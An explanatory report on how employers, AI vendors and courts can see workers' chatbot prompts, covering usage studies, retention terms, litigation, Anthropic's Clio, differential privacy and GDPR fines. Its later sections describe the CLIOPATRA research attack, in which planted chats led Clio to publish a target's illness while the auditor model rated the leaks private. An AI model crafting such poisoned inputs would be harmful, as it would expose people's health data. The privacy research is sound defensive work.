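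Users with more education sent a larger share of their ChatGPT messages for work. The share was 37% for people without a bachelor's degree, 46% for those with one and 48% for those with postgraduate education, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. It was 57% for people in computing jobs and 50% for managers, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not*, a 2025 post on an economist's blog, Sex, Drugs and Economics. Employment data were available for only some users, so these shares may not hold for everyone.

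People's uses of ChatGPT varied much less by job. Getting information was among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation, and so was making decisions and solving problems. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the top use among educators was documenting and recording information, not teaching.

The 100-user minimum protects individuals from being exposed in the results, and the clerk's department of 12 could never appear in them. But the calculation still had to match each person's messages to that person's job before averaging. The clean room also protected the outside company's records more than the users' chats, which were on OpenAI's own systems throughout. OpenAI's own policy, and the researchers' decision to follow it, kept the company from building a file on each user. A vendor with fewer rules could build individual profiles using the same technology.

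### Research that links more of a user's data

Other vendor research has gone further in linking data about the same person. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study that ran classifiers over all the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, then used a user identifier to match the results to each person's survey answers. The researchers did not use the identifier to link the records to anything else.

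In Microsoft's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model received all of each user's conversations and wrote a brief profile of the user. The profiles were only a step towards sorting the conversations by subject, and the data were de-identified. But an employer profiling its staff would do the same thing, and it took one prompt to a small, cheap model.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) matters most to workers who keep separate accounts for their job and their private life. The two OpenAI researchers studied how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to someone else's occupation. They linked the department and role that people had entered when they joined their employer's ChatGPT Business plan to more than 800,000 work-related messages that the same people had sent from their individual accounts. The researchers did not read the messages and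 reported only group results. But the study shows that OpenAI can connect the two accounts, at least for people on that plan, even where the employer cannot.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use found that 61.5% of the messages were about generic work such as emails and scheduling, 21.8% were about the user's own occupation and 16.8% were about another occupation. Of the messages that weren't about generic work, 43.5% were about another occupation. That share was 69% for people in human resources and 75% for designers.

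A manager might want such a figure for each employee, but it would be hard to interpret. A designer who asks for help with code may be learning a new skill, covering for a missing colleague, or failing at a task she should have given to someone else. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they could not see whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether the person could have done the task without AI.

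OpenAI also analyses messages from workplace accounts. For *Enterprise signals*, its report on large customers, it classified a sample of more than 10 million messages and compared use across job functions and career stages. Early-career employees used AI the most. OpenAI says that the data was aggregated and de-identified, that automated systems classified the messages, and that no employee reviewed them. Customers can ask for a benchmark that compares their organisation with others. As described, the benchmark reveals nothing about named workers.

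Anthropic uses similar methods to study conversations with Claude, through a system called Clio.

### What the terms allow

A vendor's terms determine what it may do with a user's chats, and vendors change them. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train its models on consumers' conversations. It then asked consumers to accept new terms that allowed training unless they opted out. The table gives the main vendors' terms as of early 2026, and they may have changed since.

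| Vendor | Trains models on personal chats | Advertising in personal accounts | Keeps personal chats | Trains models on workplace chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Tests in the US on the free and cheapest paid plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on | None | Up to five years if training is on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Not unless the employer opts in |
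| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns off activity history | Chats not used to target ads | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them | Not without the customer's permission |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes | 18 months by default | No, for its general models |

For workplace accounts, the employer usually decides how long to keep chats. All four vendors also offered some form of memory for personal accounts. All of them scanned chats for abuse, and their staff could read some of what the software flagged. If a worker opts out of training, their chats may therefore still be scanned, and staff may read some of them. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't train on its large customers' messages by default, but it classified millions of those messages for its report.

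Advertising gives a vendor a commercial reason to draw conclusions about users. OpenAI said it would match ads to the topic of a conversation and keep the chats private from advertisers, but choosing an ad still requires a guess about what the person wants. If the clerk asks on her own phone how much notice she has to give, an ad for a recruitment site would be a sensible match, and she could rightly infer from it that a program had predicted she might leave.

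### Monitoring programs that pass data on

Companies that make workplace monitoring software also hold data about workers, and some of it goes to advertisers and technology firms. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by signing up as an employer and installing nine widely used programs, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. They tracked what each one sent and to whom, according to Northeastern University.

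All nine programs shared workers' names, email addresses or company names with outside companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* reports 121 instances of this, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. All nine also passed on information about workers' online activity, and three could track a worker's precise location. In total, the two kinds of data went to hundreds of recipients. The researchers say that the programs did not clearly disclose this to workers and that some of the sharing may contradict the makers' privacy policies.

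The researchers warn that the recipients could draw conclusions from the data. The times when a worker has the program open show when she is on the job, and details of her device and network can identify her and her location. By combining these data with patterns of use, such as the websites she visits, the recipients could guess how committed she is to the job. The investigation documents the transfers, but the researchers raise such guesses only as a possibility.

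According to TechYes' *Bossware employer surveillance* (2026), Time Doctor replied that it uses standard marketing tools, including Meta's, but shares nothing collected by its monitoring features with the companies that provide them. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the main finding, because a login page can send a worker's name and email address to an advertising company without any screenshots or activity logs. Workers can't easily avoid the login page, because their employer chose the program.

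Although none of this concerns prompts, an employer that buys a tool to capture them is trusting its maker with far more revealing text, and the test suggests that it shouldn't rely on a privacy policy alone. The employer could use the researchers' method to check such a tool by installing it on a test machine, typing invented prompts and recording where the data go.

### The order to keep deleted chats

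Courts can override a vendor's retention terms. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted.

The order applied to personal accounts and to the plan for small teams, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise. A worker who used her own account to keep a question private, and then deleted the chat, was therefore less protected from this order than a colleague on a large employer's account. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats as of September 2025. Wang later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

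The risk to any one user was small, because the newspaper's lawyers were looking for copies of articles, not workplace grievances, and the court restricted how they could use the chats. But none of these users was a party to the lawsuit, and none could have avoided this risk by reading the terms more carefully. Zaman and Garimella's experiment also suggests that a reader with many messages from one person can still infer a lot about them after someone has removed the obvious details.

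### Heppner: a chatbot is not a lawyer

In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and the *work product* doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff (2026), ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that neither protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), neither the judge nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

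FBI agents searching Heppner's home seized about 31 documents that recorded his chats, so the government did not need to ask Anthropic for them. He had written the chats after receiving a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence in a criminal investigation.

His lawyers argued that he had given Claude information he learned from them, that he was preparing to talk to them, and that he later sent them the results. But they conceded they had not told him to use Claude, according to Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI*. To be privileged, a communication must be between client and lawyer, confidential, and for legal advice. Rakoff concluded that the documents failed at least two of these tests and probably all three.

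Rakoff applied the ordinary rules of privilege to one set of facts, according to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. The analysis therefore calls it an overstatement to conclude, as some commentators did, that anyone who uses AI on a legal matter gives up privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* says a client may have a better claim if they use an assistant on a lawyer's instructions, or use a company's AI system with assurances of confidentiality.

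The second of those exceptions would do little to help the payroll clerk. If she hired a lawyer over her complaint, she might paste the lawyer's advice into an assistant to have it explained. If she used her workplace account, any promise of confidentiality was made to her employer, which is now her opponent and can read the archive. If she used a public chatbot on her own phone, the employer's lawyers can cite *Heppner* and ask for both her question and the advice she pasted.

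The clerk might do better by relying on *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki pairs with *Heppner*. In *Warner*, a federal court in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself in an employment discrimination suit had prepared with AI. Both are trial court rulings, so other judges can decide differently. For now, it would be safer for the clerk to consult her lawyer before using a chatbot.

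### Krafton: a chief executive's plan

The *Krafton* case shows how a court can use chats as evidence of what someone intended. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more (an *earnout*) if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. The contract left the studio's founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and allowed Krafton to fire them only for specific causes such as deliberate dishonesty.

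In spring 2025, Krafton forecast that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would probably trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague, Maria Park, warned him that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit, and Kim then consulted ChatGPT.

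Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, described what followed in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026). ChatGPT at first answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At its suggestion, Kim set up a task force, "Project X", to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. ChatGPT also drafted a strategy in case no deal was possible, which recommended repeating that "protecting quality and fan trust" was the highest priority and locking the studio out of the online store where it planned to sell the game. Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month. In July it fired the three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

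Krafton later dropped that explanation and argued instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that these reasons were pretexts. She gave Gill his job back and extended the earnout period by the length of time he had been out of the job.

Kim's chats were damaging because they showed the reasoning behind the dismissals. They also showed that ChatGPT's plan had recommended the public message about quality as a tactic. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, attribute much of the result to the chats. But Will had plenty of other evidence. Three weeks after ChatGPT drafted its strategy, a colleague told Kim on Slack that a takeover might be easier than a deal, and Kim replied, "Set a date." Will might well have reached the same decision without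 the chats.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The court learned of that conversation anyway, because he had complained to Park on Slack about ChatGPT's answer. He had also sent ChatGPT's strategy to another colleague. Evidence of a conversation with an assistant can therefore survive in the emails and messages of everyone the user discussed it with, however long the vendor keeps the chat itself.

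The law firm Sidley concludes from the case, in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, that executives' prompts may be open to discovery and may not be privileged if no lawyer's advice is involved. On 1 July 2026, Krafton disclosed that the former owners' representative had withdrawn the suit by agreement, but it did not reveal the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill is leaving the studio again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*).

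Few dismissals involve hundreds of millions of dollars, and a payroll clerk's lawyer could not afford a search on that scale but may not need one. If the clerk's manager asks Copilot how to word her dismissal so that it doesn't look like a response to her complaint, her lawyer can ask for the manager's prompts that mention her.

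## Technical limits on profiling: Anthropic's Clio and Microsoft's Productivity Score

Judges could read Heppner's and Kim's chats because copies existed that investigators or opponents could trace to them. Some technical measures make such copies harder to obtain or trace. A product can show managers only group averages, a vendor can add random error to the statistics it publishes, and some systems never give the vendor readable text.

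### Microsoft takes out the names

Productivity Score rated how fully a company used Microsoft 365 by adding up eight categories worth 100 points each, such as meetings, teamwork and network connectivity. A preview version in 2020 also listed employees by name with what each had done in the apps over 28 days. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, pointed out that a manager could see how many days someone had sent emails or used chat, according to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*.

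After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed the names from Productivity Score. The five categories about people's behaviour would show figures only for the whole organisation, while the three technical categories kept device identifiers so that support staff could fix faults. Microsoft said it had never designed the score to rate individuals. That may be true of the score, but the preview still let managers look people up. The change affected only what Productivity Score displayed, and it required no new technology, so Microsoft could make it in days.

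### What the Copilot dashboard shows

Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which measures how staff use its AI assistant, compares groups rather than named people. By default it leaves out any group of fewer than 10 employees, but the employer's administrators can lower that minimum to five. Microsoft (2024) removed the minimum for company-wide figures, so in a firm where three people use Copilot, those figures describe just those three.

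The payroll department has 12 clerks, enough for the dashboard to show it as a group. Its manager could learn how many of them use Copilot but not which ones. If an administrator lowered the minimum group size to five, the dashboard could also show the five clerks who handle overtime as a group. Companies can compare staff by region, job function and type of manager, according to itelio's *Microsoft Copilot dashboard (in Viva Insights)*. Each added filter makes the groups smaller.

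Employers can still get data on individuals elsewhere. The dashboard is part of Viva Insights, Microsoft's product for analysing how people work. Employers can let workers opt out of its detailed results, but Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* warns that opting out does not cover Copilot usage data, which remain available "at the row level", as separate lines of data instead of group totals. Purview's audit record also names users. The minimum group size therefore limits what a manager can see with only the dashboard, but it does not stop an employer from looking at individuals.

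### How subtraction defeats a minimum group size

Suppose the dashboard shows that a team of ten averaged 12 prompts per person per day last week. A second view, filtered by length of service, leaves out one new colleague and shows that the other nine averaged 11. The full team sent 10 × 12 = 120 prompts a day and the nine sent 9 × 11 = 99, so the new colleague averaged 120 − 99 = 21, although the dashboard never showed a figure for one person.

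Microsoft's default minimum of 10 would have hidden the group of nine, but a minimum of five would not. Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem, because the same subtraction works with groups of 11 and 10, or 1,000 and 999. The software checks the size of each group but not how much the two groups differ.

Rounding helps somewhat. If the dashboard showed only whole-number averages, the ten people's total could be from 115 to 125 and the nine people's from 94.5 to 103.5. The new colleague's figure would then lie between 11.5 and 30.5. With 1,000 people, rounding would hide her figure.

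Administrators can also exclude chosen employees from the dashboard, which Microsoft allows for legal or ethical reasons. If the dashboard then recalculated the same week without the excluded person, comparing the old and new averages would reveal that person's use.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's Clio applies a group minimum to what people write instead of how often they write. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT sorted messages into categories that the researchers had chosen beforehand, whereas Clio finds the categories in the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

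1. A small Claude model reads a conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and other proper nouns.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means places a chosen number of centre points among them and assigns each summary to the nearest one.
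3. Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Someone who had 500 chats about the same manager could not form a group alone.
4. A larger Claude model names and describes each remaining group. It sees 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, but not the conversations.
5. Another model, the auditor, rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio deletes those that reveal private information. A rating of 3, which is acceptable, means that the text might narrow the writer down to a few thousand people.
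6. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse on a map or as a tree.

If the payroll clerk asked about her complaint on a personal Claude account, the first step might produce "The user asked how to file a formal complaint about a manager." An analyst would see her only as one of many people in a group about workplace disputes. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an employer could easily afford to run something similar on its own logs.

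To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they had the auditor rate material from 5,000 real conversations at each stage. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw chats and 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final descriptions scored 3 or below.

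Those results depend on the auditor, which correctly classified about 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. The researchers made the private examples in that set by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. The test therefore showed that the auditor can detect details that look private, but it was a weaker test of whether the auditor can detect when several ordinary facts together identify one person.

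Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. For those runs it switches off the group minimums and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Clio's privacy therefore depends on how Anthropic configures it and who is allowed to use it. The published results leave out business customers, though Anthropic runs safety checks on some business traffic. It excludes certain trusted organisations from all this analysis because it has agreed to keep none of their data.

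### What later tests found

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received descriptions and counts but no chats.

Before publishing those results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

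The specialists worked only from finished results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who can also add conversations to the data before Clio analyses them. They built a local copy of Clio and hid invented medical chats among real public ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and planted chats meant to make Clio include the target's illness in a published description.

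The attack worked on up to 65% of the target chats, depending on which models ran the system, and the illnesses it extracted were almost always correct. It worked less often on Claude models, especially with more data. When the attacker knew five symptoms, its success rate on them fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 2% with 100,000. The auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness, and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common facts. Its original test had not ruled out this weakness.

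Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders access creates new motives to try, and that the Imperial audit did not test for planted chats. Anthropic is probably right that the attack is not worth the effort when the target is one worker among millions of Claude users.

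An employer that ran a similar tool on its own staff would come much closer to the experiment's conditions. It might have a few thousand chats and analyse all of them. A manager would already know a clerk's age, department and sick days, could type chats into the same system, and might receive the report.

Readers can also use subtraction to work out counts that Clio hides. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio may hide the high-frustration category for being too small, but readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it helps to expose someone.

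### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. The usual way to meet it is to add random error. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version of Clio that satisfies the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

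Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr stands for probability and e is about 2.718. The formula means that whatever the procedure publishes would have been almost as likely if the record had not existed. Epsilon (ε), the *privacy budget*, limits how much the probability can change, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε at 0.04, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.04. With ε at 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε at 10 it is about 22,000, which provides very little protection.

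Suppose the dashboard for the team of ten counts no more than 50 prompts a day from anyone and publishes each total with an ε of 1. A common method adds random error with an average size of 50 ÷ 1 = 50. The total of 120 might come out as 85 and the total of 99 as 130, so subtracting them would no longer reveal how many prompts the new colleague sent. But the team's average, which is really 12, would also typically be wrong by five prompts. Across 10,000 employees, the same error would shift the average by only 0.005. Differential privacy therefore suits a vendor with millions of users much better than a manager with 12 clerks.

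Urania adds random error when it places each group's centre point, counts the conversations in the group, and counts keywords. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords from a prepared list. A language model then describes each group from its most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation or summary. An instruction hidden in a planted chat therefore never reaches the model that writes the description.

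Stronger privacy makes the results less detailed. As Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy budget, the share of topics that their private version had in common with an ordinary one fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Rare topics probably disappear first, which protects the few people who wrote about them but could also hide a problem that a small group of workers shares.

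Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with an ε of 25, which gives very weak privacy protection. Between 15% and 51% of the illnesses it extracted were correct, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were correct, so a product can be called differentially private and still leak private information.

Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04, and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google method, which produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real chats. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without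 using up more of the privacy budget. In tests on public chats, answers to factual questions based on this method were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those based on earlier private methods.

### One conversation or a whole year of them

In all three Google papers, the guarantee protects each conversation separately. Someone who has many conversations gets less protection because the privacy budgets add up.

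Suppose the clerk discusses her dispute in 30 conversations, all included in an analysis with an ε of 0.04. The budget for her whole history is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, and the factor rises from 1.04 to 3.3. With 250 conversations, about one per working day for a year, the budget is 10 and the factor is 22,000. The published result might hide whether any particular conversation took place but still reveal that someone in her department has complained about a manager all year.

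The guarantee's limit to single conversations probably matters little in Google's study, because a random sample of worldwide traffic is unlikely to contain many conversations from one person. It matters a great deal in a company's log, which holds every conversation each worker has had on the company's account. Liu and colleagues call extending the guarantee to all of a user's conversations an important open problem. An employer could approximate that broader guarantee by analysing one conversation per worker, but would discard most of its data.

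Differential privacy also protects only published information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place.

### Keeping the text from its readers

Other measures limit who holds readable text. Under *zero retention*, the vendor deletes each prompt after answering it, so it can't analyze the prompt later and has no old chats to give a court. But a court may order a vendor to start keeping chats, as one did with OpenAI. Zero retention also doesn't affect copies that the employer captures itself.

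A model that runs on the worker's device sends the vendor nothing. If the device is her own phone, her employer gets nothing either. If it is a company laptop, software on it can still capture what she types. A court can also order her to hand over whatever the device has saved. Heppner's copies were in his own home, so an on-device model would not have protected him. Models small enough for a phone are also weaker than those in data centres, which gives workers a reason to go back to ChatGPT.

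Sealed processing tries to combine a powerful model with that kind of privacy. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading the data inside. Chen and colleagues mention that Google has combined this method with differential privacy to summarise text. If the hardware is sound and the software inside doesn't send the prompts out, the vendor cannot read them or hand them over. However, encryption does not keep a worker's prompts from the employer when the employer holds the key, as in Cloudflare's gateway.

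Finally, a filter can remove personal details before a prompt leaves the device. It would work well on the pay data that the clerk pasted, because the assistant can repair a formula without her colleagues' names. It would protect the clerk herself less, because her account identifies her and a filtered prompt can still reveal personal traits. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, models told to omit personal information still left the person's gender in more than half of the medical summaries. Earlier research on donated chats found that a model could often guess gender and country after such filtering.

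| Measure | Employer | Vendor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Blocks people who see only the dashboard | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Differential privacy | Blocks people who see only the statistics | Not blocked from the original chats | Not blocked from the original chats |
| Zero retention | Not blocked if it captures prompts itself | Blocked after it has answered | Blocked at the vendor, unless it orders the vendor to keep chats; not blocked from other copies |
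| Model on the device | Blocked on the worker's own phone, not on a company laptop | Blocked | Not blocked from saved chats |
| Sealed processing | Not blocked if it captures prompts or holds the key | Blocked, if the seal works | Blocked at the vendor, not from other copies |
| Removing personal details | Not blocked if it captures prompts before the filter | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |

Against an employer that captures prompts on the machines it manages, the worker's own device does more for her than any of the cryptography.

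### Do security and legal duties require full logs?

Employers object that without complete records they could not investigate leaks or meet their legal duties, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic built Clio to avoid reading chats, but it turns off the privacy layers when it looks for abuse, because group totals don't identify which account to close. Tamkin and colleagues also concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and a company's security team is often looking for a single case. A company that kept no records also could not investigate a later report of misconduct, such as threats written with the assistant.

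This is a good argument against zero retention for everyone, but not against group minimums or differential privacy in reports to managers, because the company can have those and still keep the original chats for investigators. In one of Anthropic's own investigations, Clio grouped chats from many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of those chats broke the rules by itself. Designated staff investigated the accounts only after Clio had grouped the chats, and found that they were part of a coordinated scheme. An employer could likewise start from patterns and open named chats only when it had a reason.

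The objection is also weaker when the model runs on the device. A security team worries mainly about company data reaching outsiders, and a prompt that never leaves the laptop cannot leak through a vendor. A thief could still use the model to plan, but copying the customer database would leave traces in the company's other systems.

Legal duties do not apply equally to every prompt. A payroll department may need a record of who changed a formula, but not of a clerk's question about her numb hand. An employer could log the assistant used for accounts and payroll, and offer a second, unlogged assistant that runs on the device for personal questions. Some people would put company business into the unlogged one, so the company would have to accept a few gaps in its records.

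Anthropic already accepts such gaps when it exempts trusted organisations from storage and analysis. A company can negotiate this kind of exemption with its vendor, but the clerk has no comparable way to get one from her employer.

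## Fines for profiling workers: a Nuremberg service centre and Amazon's French warehouses

A clerk who can't persuade her employer to keep her prompts out of its logs may still have some legal protection, at least in the European Union. EU data protection rules cover any record about an identifiable person, including a prompt stored under her name or under a code that someone can trace back to her. Two large fines, neither involving an AI assistant, show how regulators have applied those rules to files on workers. One was against the clothing retailer H&M, which kept notes on employees' private lives, and the other was against Amazon, which timed its warehouse staff.

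### The rules

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 2018. It makes employers responsible for how they use staff records, even when a vendor stores them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An employer needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is one, but it rarely works between a boss and an employee, because it must be freely given and an employee may worry about annoying the person who writes her appraisal. People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, and the regulation's preamble rules it out where one side clearly has more power than the other. Employers therefore usually rely on the employment contract, on a legal duty such as reporting tax, or on their *legitimate interests*. That last ground applies only if the employer has a genuine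 interest, the data use is necessary for it, and the worker's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Article 5 adds conditions that apply whatever the legal ground. Under *purpose limitation*, an employer may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. If a company stores prompts to investigate leaks and a manager later uses them in an appraisal, the company will struggle to show that the two purposes are compatible. Under *data minimisation*, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Article 5 also requires the data to be accurate.

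The employer has to tell workers in plain language what it collects, why and for how long, and give them a copy if they ask.

Some kinds of data have extra protection, including data about health, religious belief, political opinions and trade union membership. An employer may not use them unless a specific exception applies, such as a duty under employment law. A payroll department can record sick days to pay sick pay, but that exception doesn't cover a manager who is curious about the diagnosis.

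The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone, including through profiling, when they seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Uber's software had blocked drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, with no human involved, and blocked drivers couldn't earn. Uber said it would appeal against a "disproportionate fine" over historic practices (Gilbert, 2026, *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*). An employer that let a program dismiss everyone below a certain prompt score would have the same problem. If a manager considered the score and made a real decision, this restriction wouldn't apply, but all the regulation's others would.

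Individual countries can add their own rules for employment. Works council rights, the EU's AI Act and its directive on platform work add further rules.

### The Nuremberg notes

H&M's online shop business ran a service centre in Nuremberg with several hundred employees. From at least 2014, team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with staff who returned from holiday or sick leave, even after a short absence. Many team leaders then wrote down what the person had done on holiday, or their symptoms and diagnosis. Some also learned about employees' private lives from casual conversations on the office floor, from harmless details to family problems and religious beliefs, and recorded part of what they heard.

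The notes went onto a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them. Team leaders sometimes updated them over long periods, recording how a person's illness or family trouble developed. Managers combined the notes with close evaluations of each person's work and used the resulting profiles in decisions about their jobs, according to the Hamburg regulator's announcement, *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), republished by the European Data Protection Board.

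This went on for about five years. Then, in October 2019, a configuration error opened the drive to the whole company for several hours. H&M says it immediately reported the security breach to the Hamburg authority, but the authority says it learned about the notes from press reports. Both may be true if the company's first report described a technical fault but not the files' contents.

Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, had jurisdiction because H&M had its registered office there. He ordered the company to freeze the drive and hand it over. His office analysed about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned witnesses, who confirmed what the files showed. In October 2020 it announced a fine of €35,258,707.95.

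H&M apologised and said the practices had broken its own guidelines. It also agreed to pay the employees compensation, which Caspar's office called considerable and unprecedented after a data protection incident. The company appointed a data protection coordinator, introduced monthly status reports, improved protection for whistleblowers and set up a procedure for employees who ask to see their data. The law firm Simmons & Simmons adds in *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* that the company changed managers at the centre and gave its leaders more training.

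### Prompts as personnel notes

A payroll clerk who asks an assistant about numbness in her hand has described a symptom, the kind of information H&M's team leaders wrote down. It keeps its special protection even though she typed it herself. The regulation has an exception for health data that people have plainly made public, but a question on a company account isn't public. Asking it also doesn't mean she consents to her employer using the answer in an appraisal.

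An employer could argue, with some justification, that an archive of prompts differs from the notes kept at H&M. A team leader there chose to record a colleague's diagnosis, whereas an employer with a retention policy keeps the clerk's question along with everyone's spreadsheet queries, and may have good security or legal reasons for doing so. The archive starts to resemble the Nuremberg drive when someone searches it for a worker's illness or complaint and lets the result affect her job.

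Copilot's memory is closer to the notes, because the software picks out facts about a person and keeps them. If Microsoft lets administrators preserve old versions of these memories, an employer could hold a record much like the drive, including how a personal problem developed over time, without any manager writing it.

Caspar's office objected especially to the combination of private details with records of people's work, which it called a "particularly intensive encroachment" on workers' rights. H&M's managers needed years of conversations to gather both, but an assistant's log contains both from the start. A manager who reads the clerk's prompts to judge her skill with formulas will also read about her numb hand and the complaint she is planning.

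H&M's drive had loose access limits, which failed for an afternoon or so because of a configuration error. Microsoft restricts access to prompts more tightly, to people in certain roles, but a mistake in assigning those roles could expose far more text than 60 gigabytes of managers' notes.

The comparison with H&M is weaker on how the employer obtained the information. At H&M, superiors questioned staff returning to work, and refusing to chat about an illness would have been awkward. Nobody asked the clerk about her hand, and she could have used her own phone instead. An employer that tells staff exactly what it stores, and asks them to keep private matters out of the assistant, has a better defence than H&M had. But these steps mostly address the complaint about transparency. They don't make appraising staff compatible with the security purpose of the archive, or create an exception for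 health data.

A team leader who recorded a diagnosis after a sick-leave talk knew whose it was, but the clerk's prompt may not show whose numbness she means. If she was asking for her mother, an employer that recorded the numbness as the clerk's own would also breach the rule on accuracy.

### Amazon's scanners

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large French warehouses, where workers use handheld scanners to store, pick and pack items. The company used data from the scans to measure the quality and speed of each person's work, and their inactivity. In 2019 it had 6,200 warehouse employees in France and 21,000 temporary workers, according to *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, an analysis of the case on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog.

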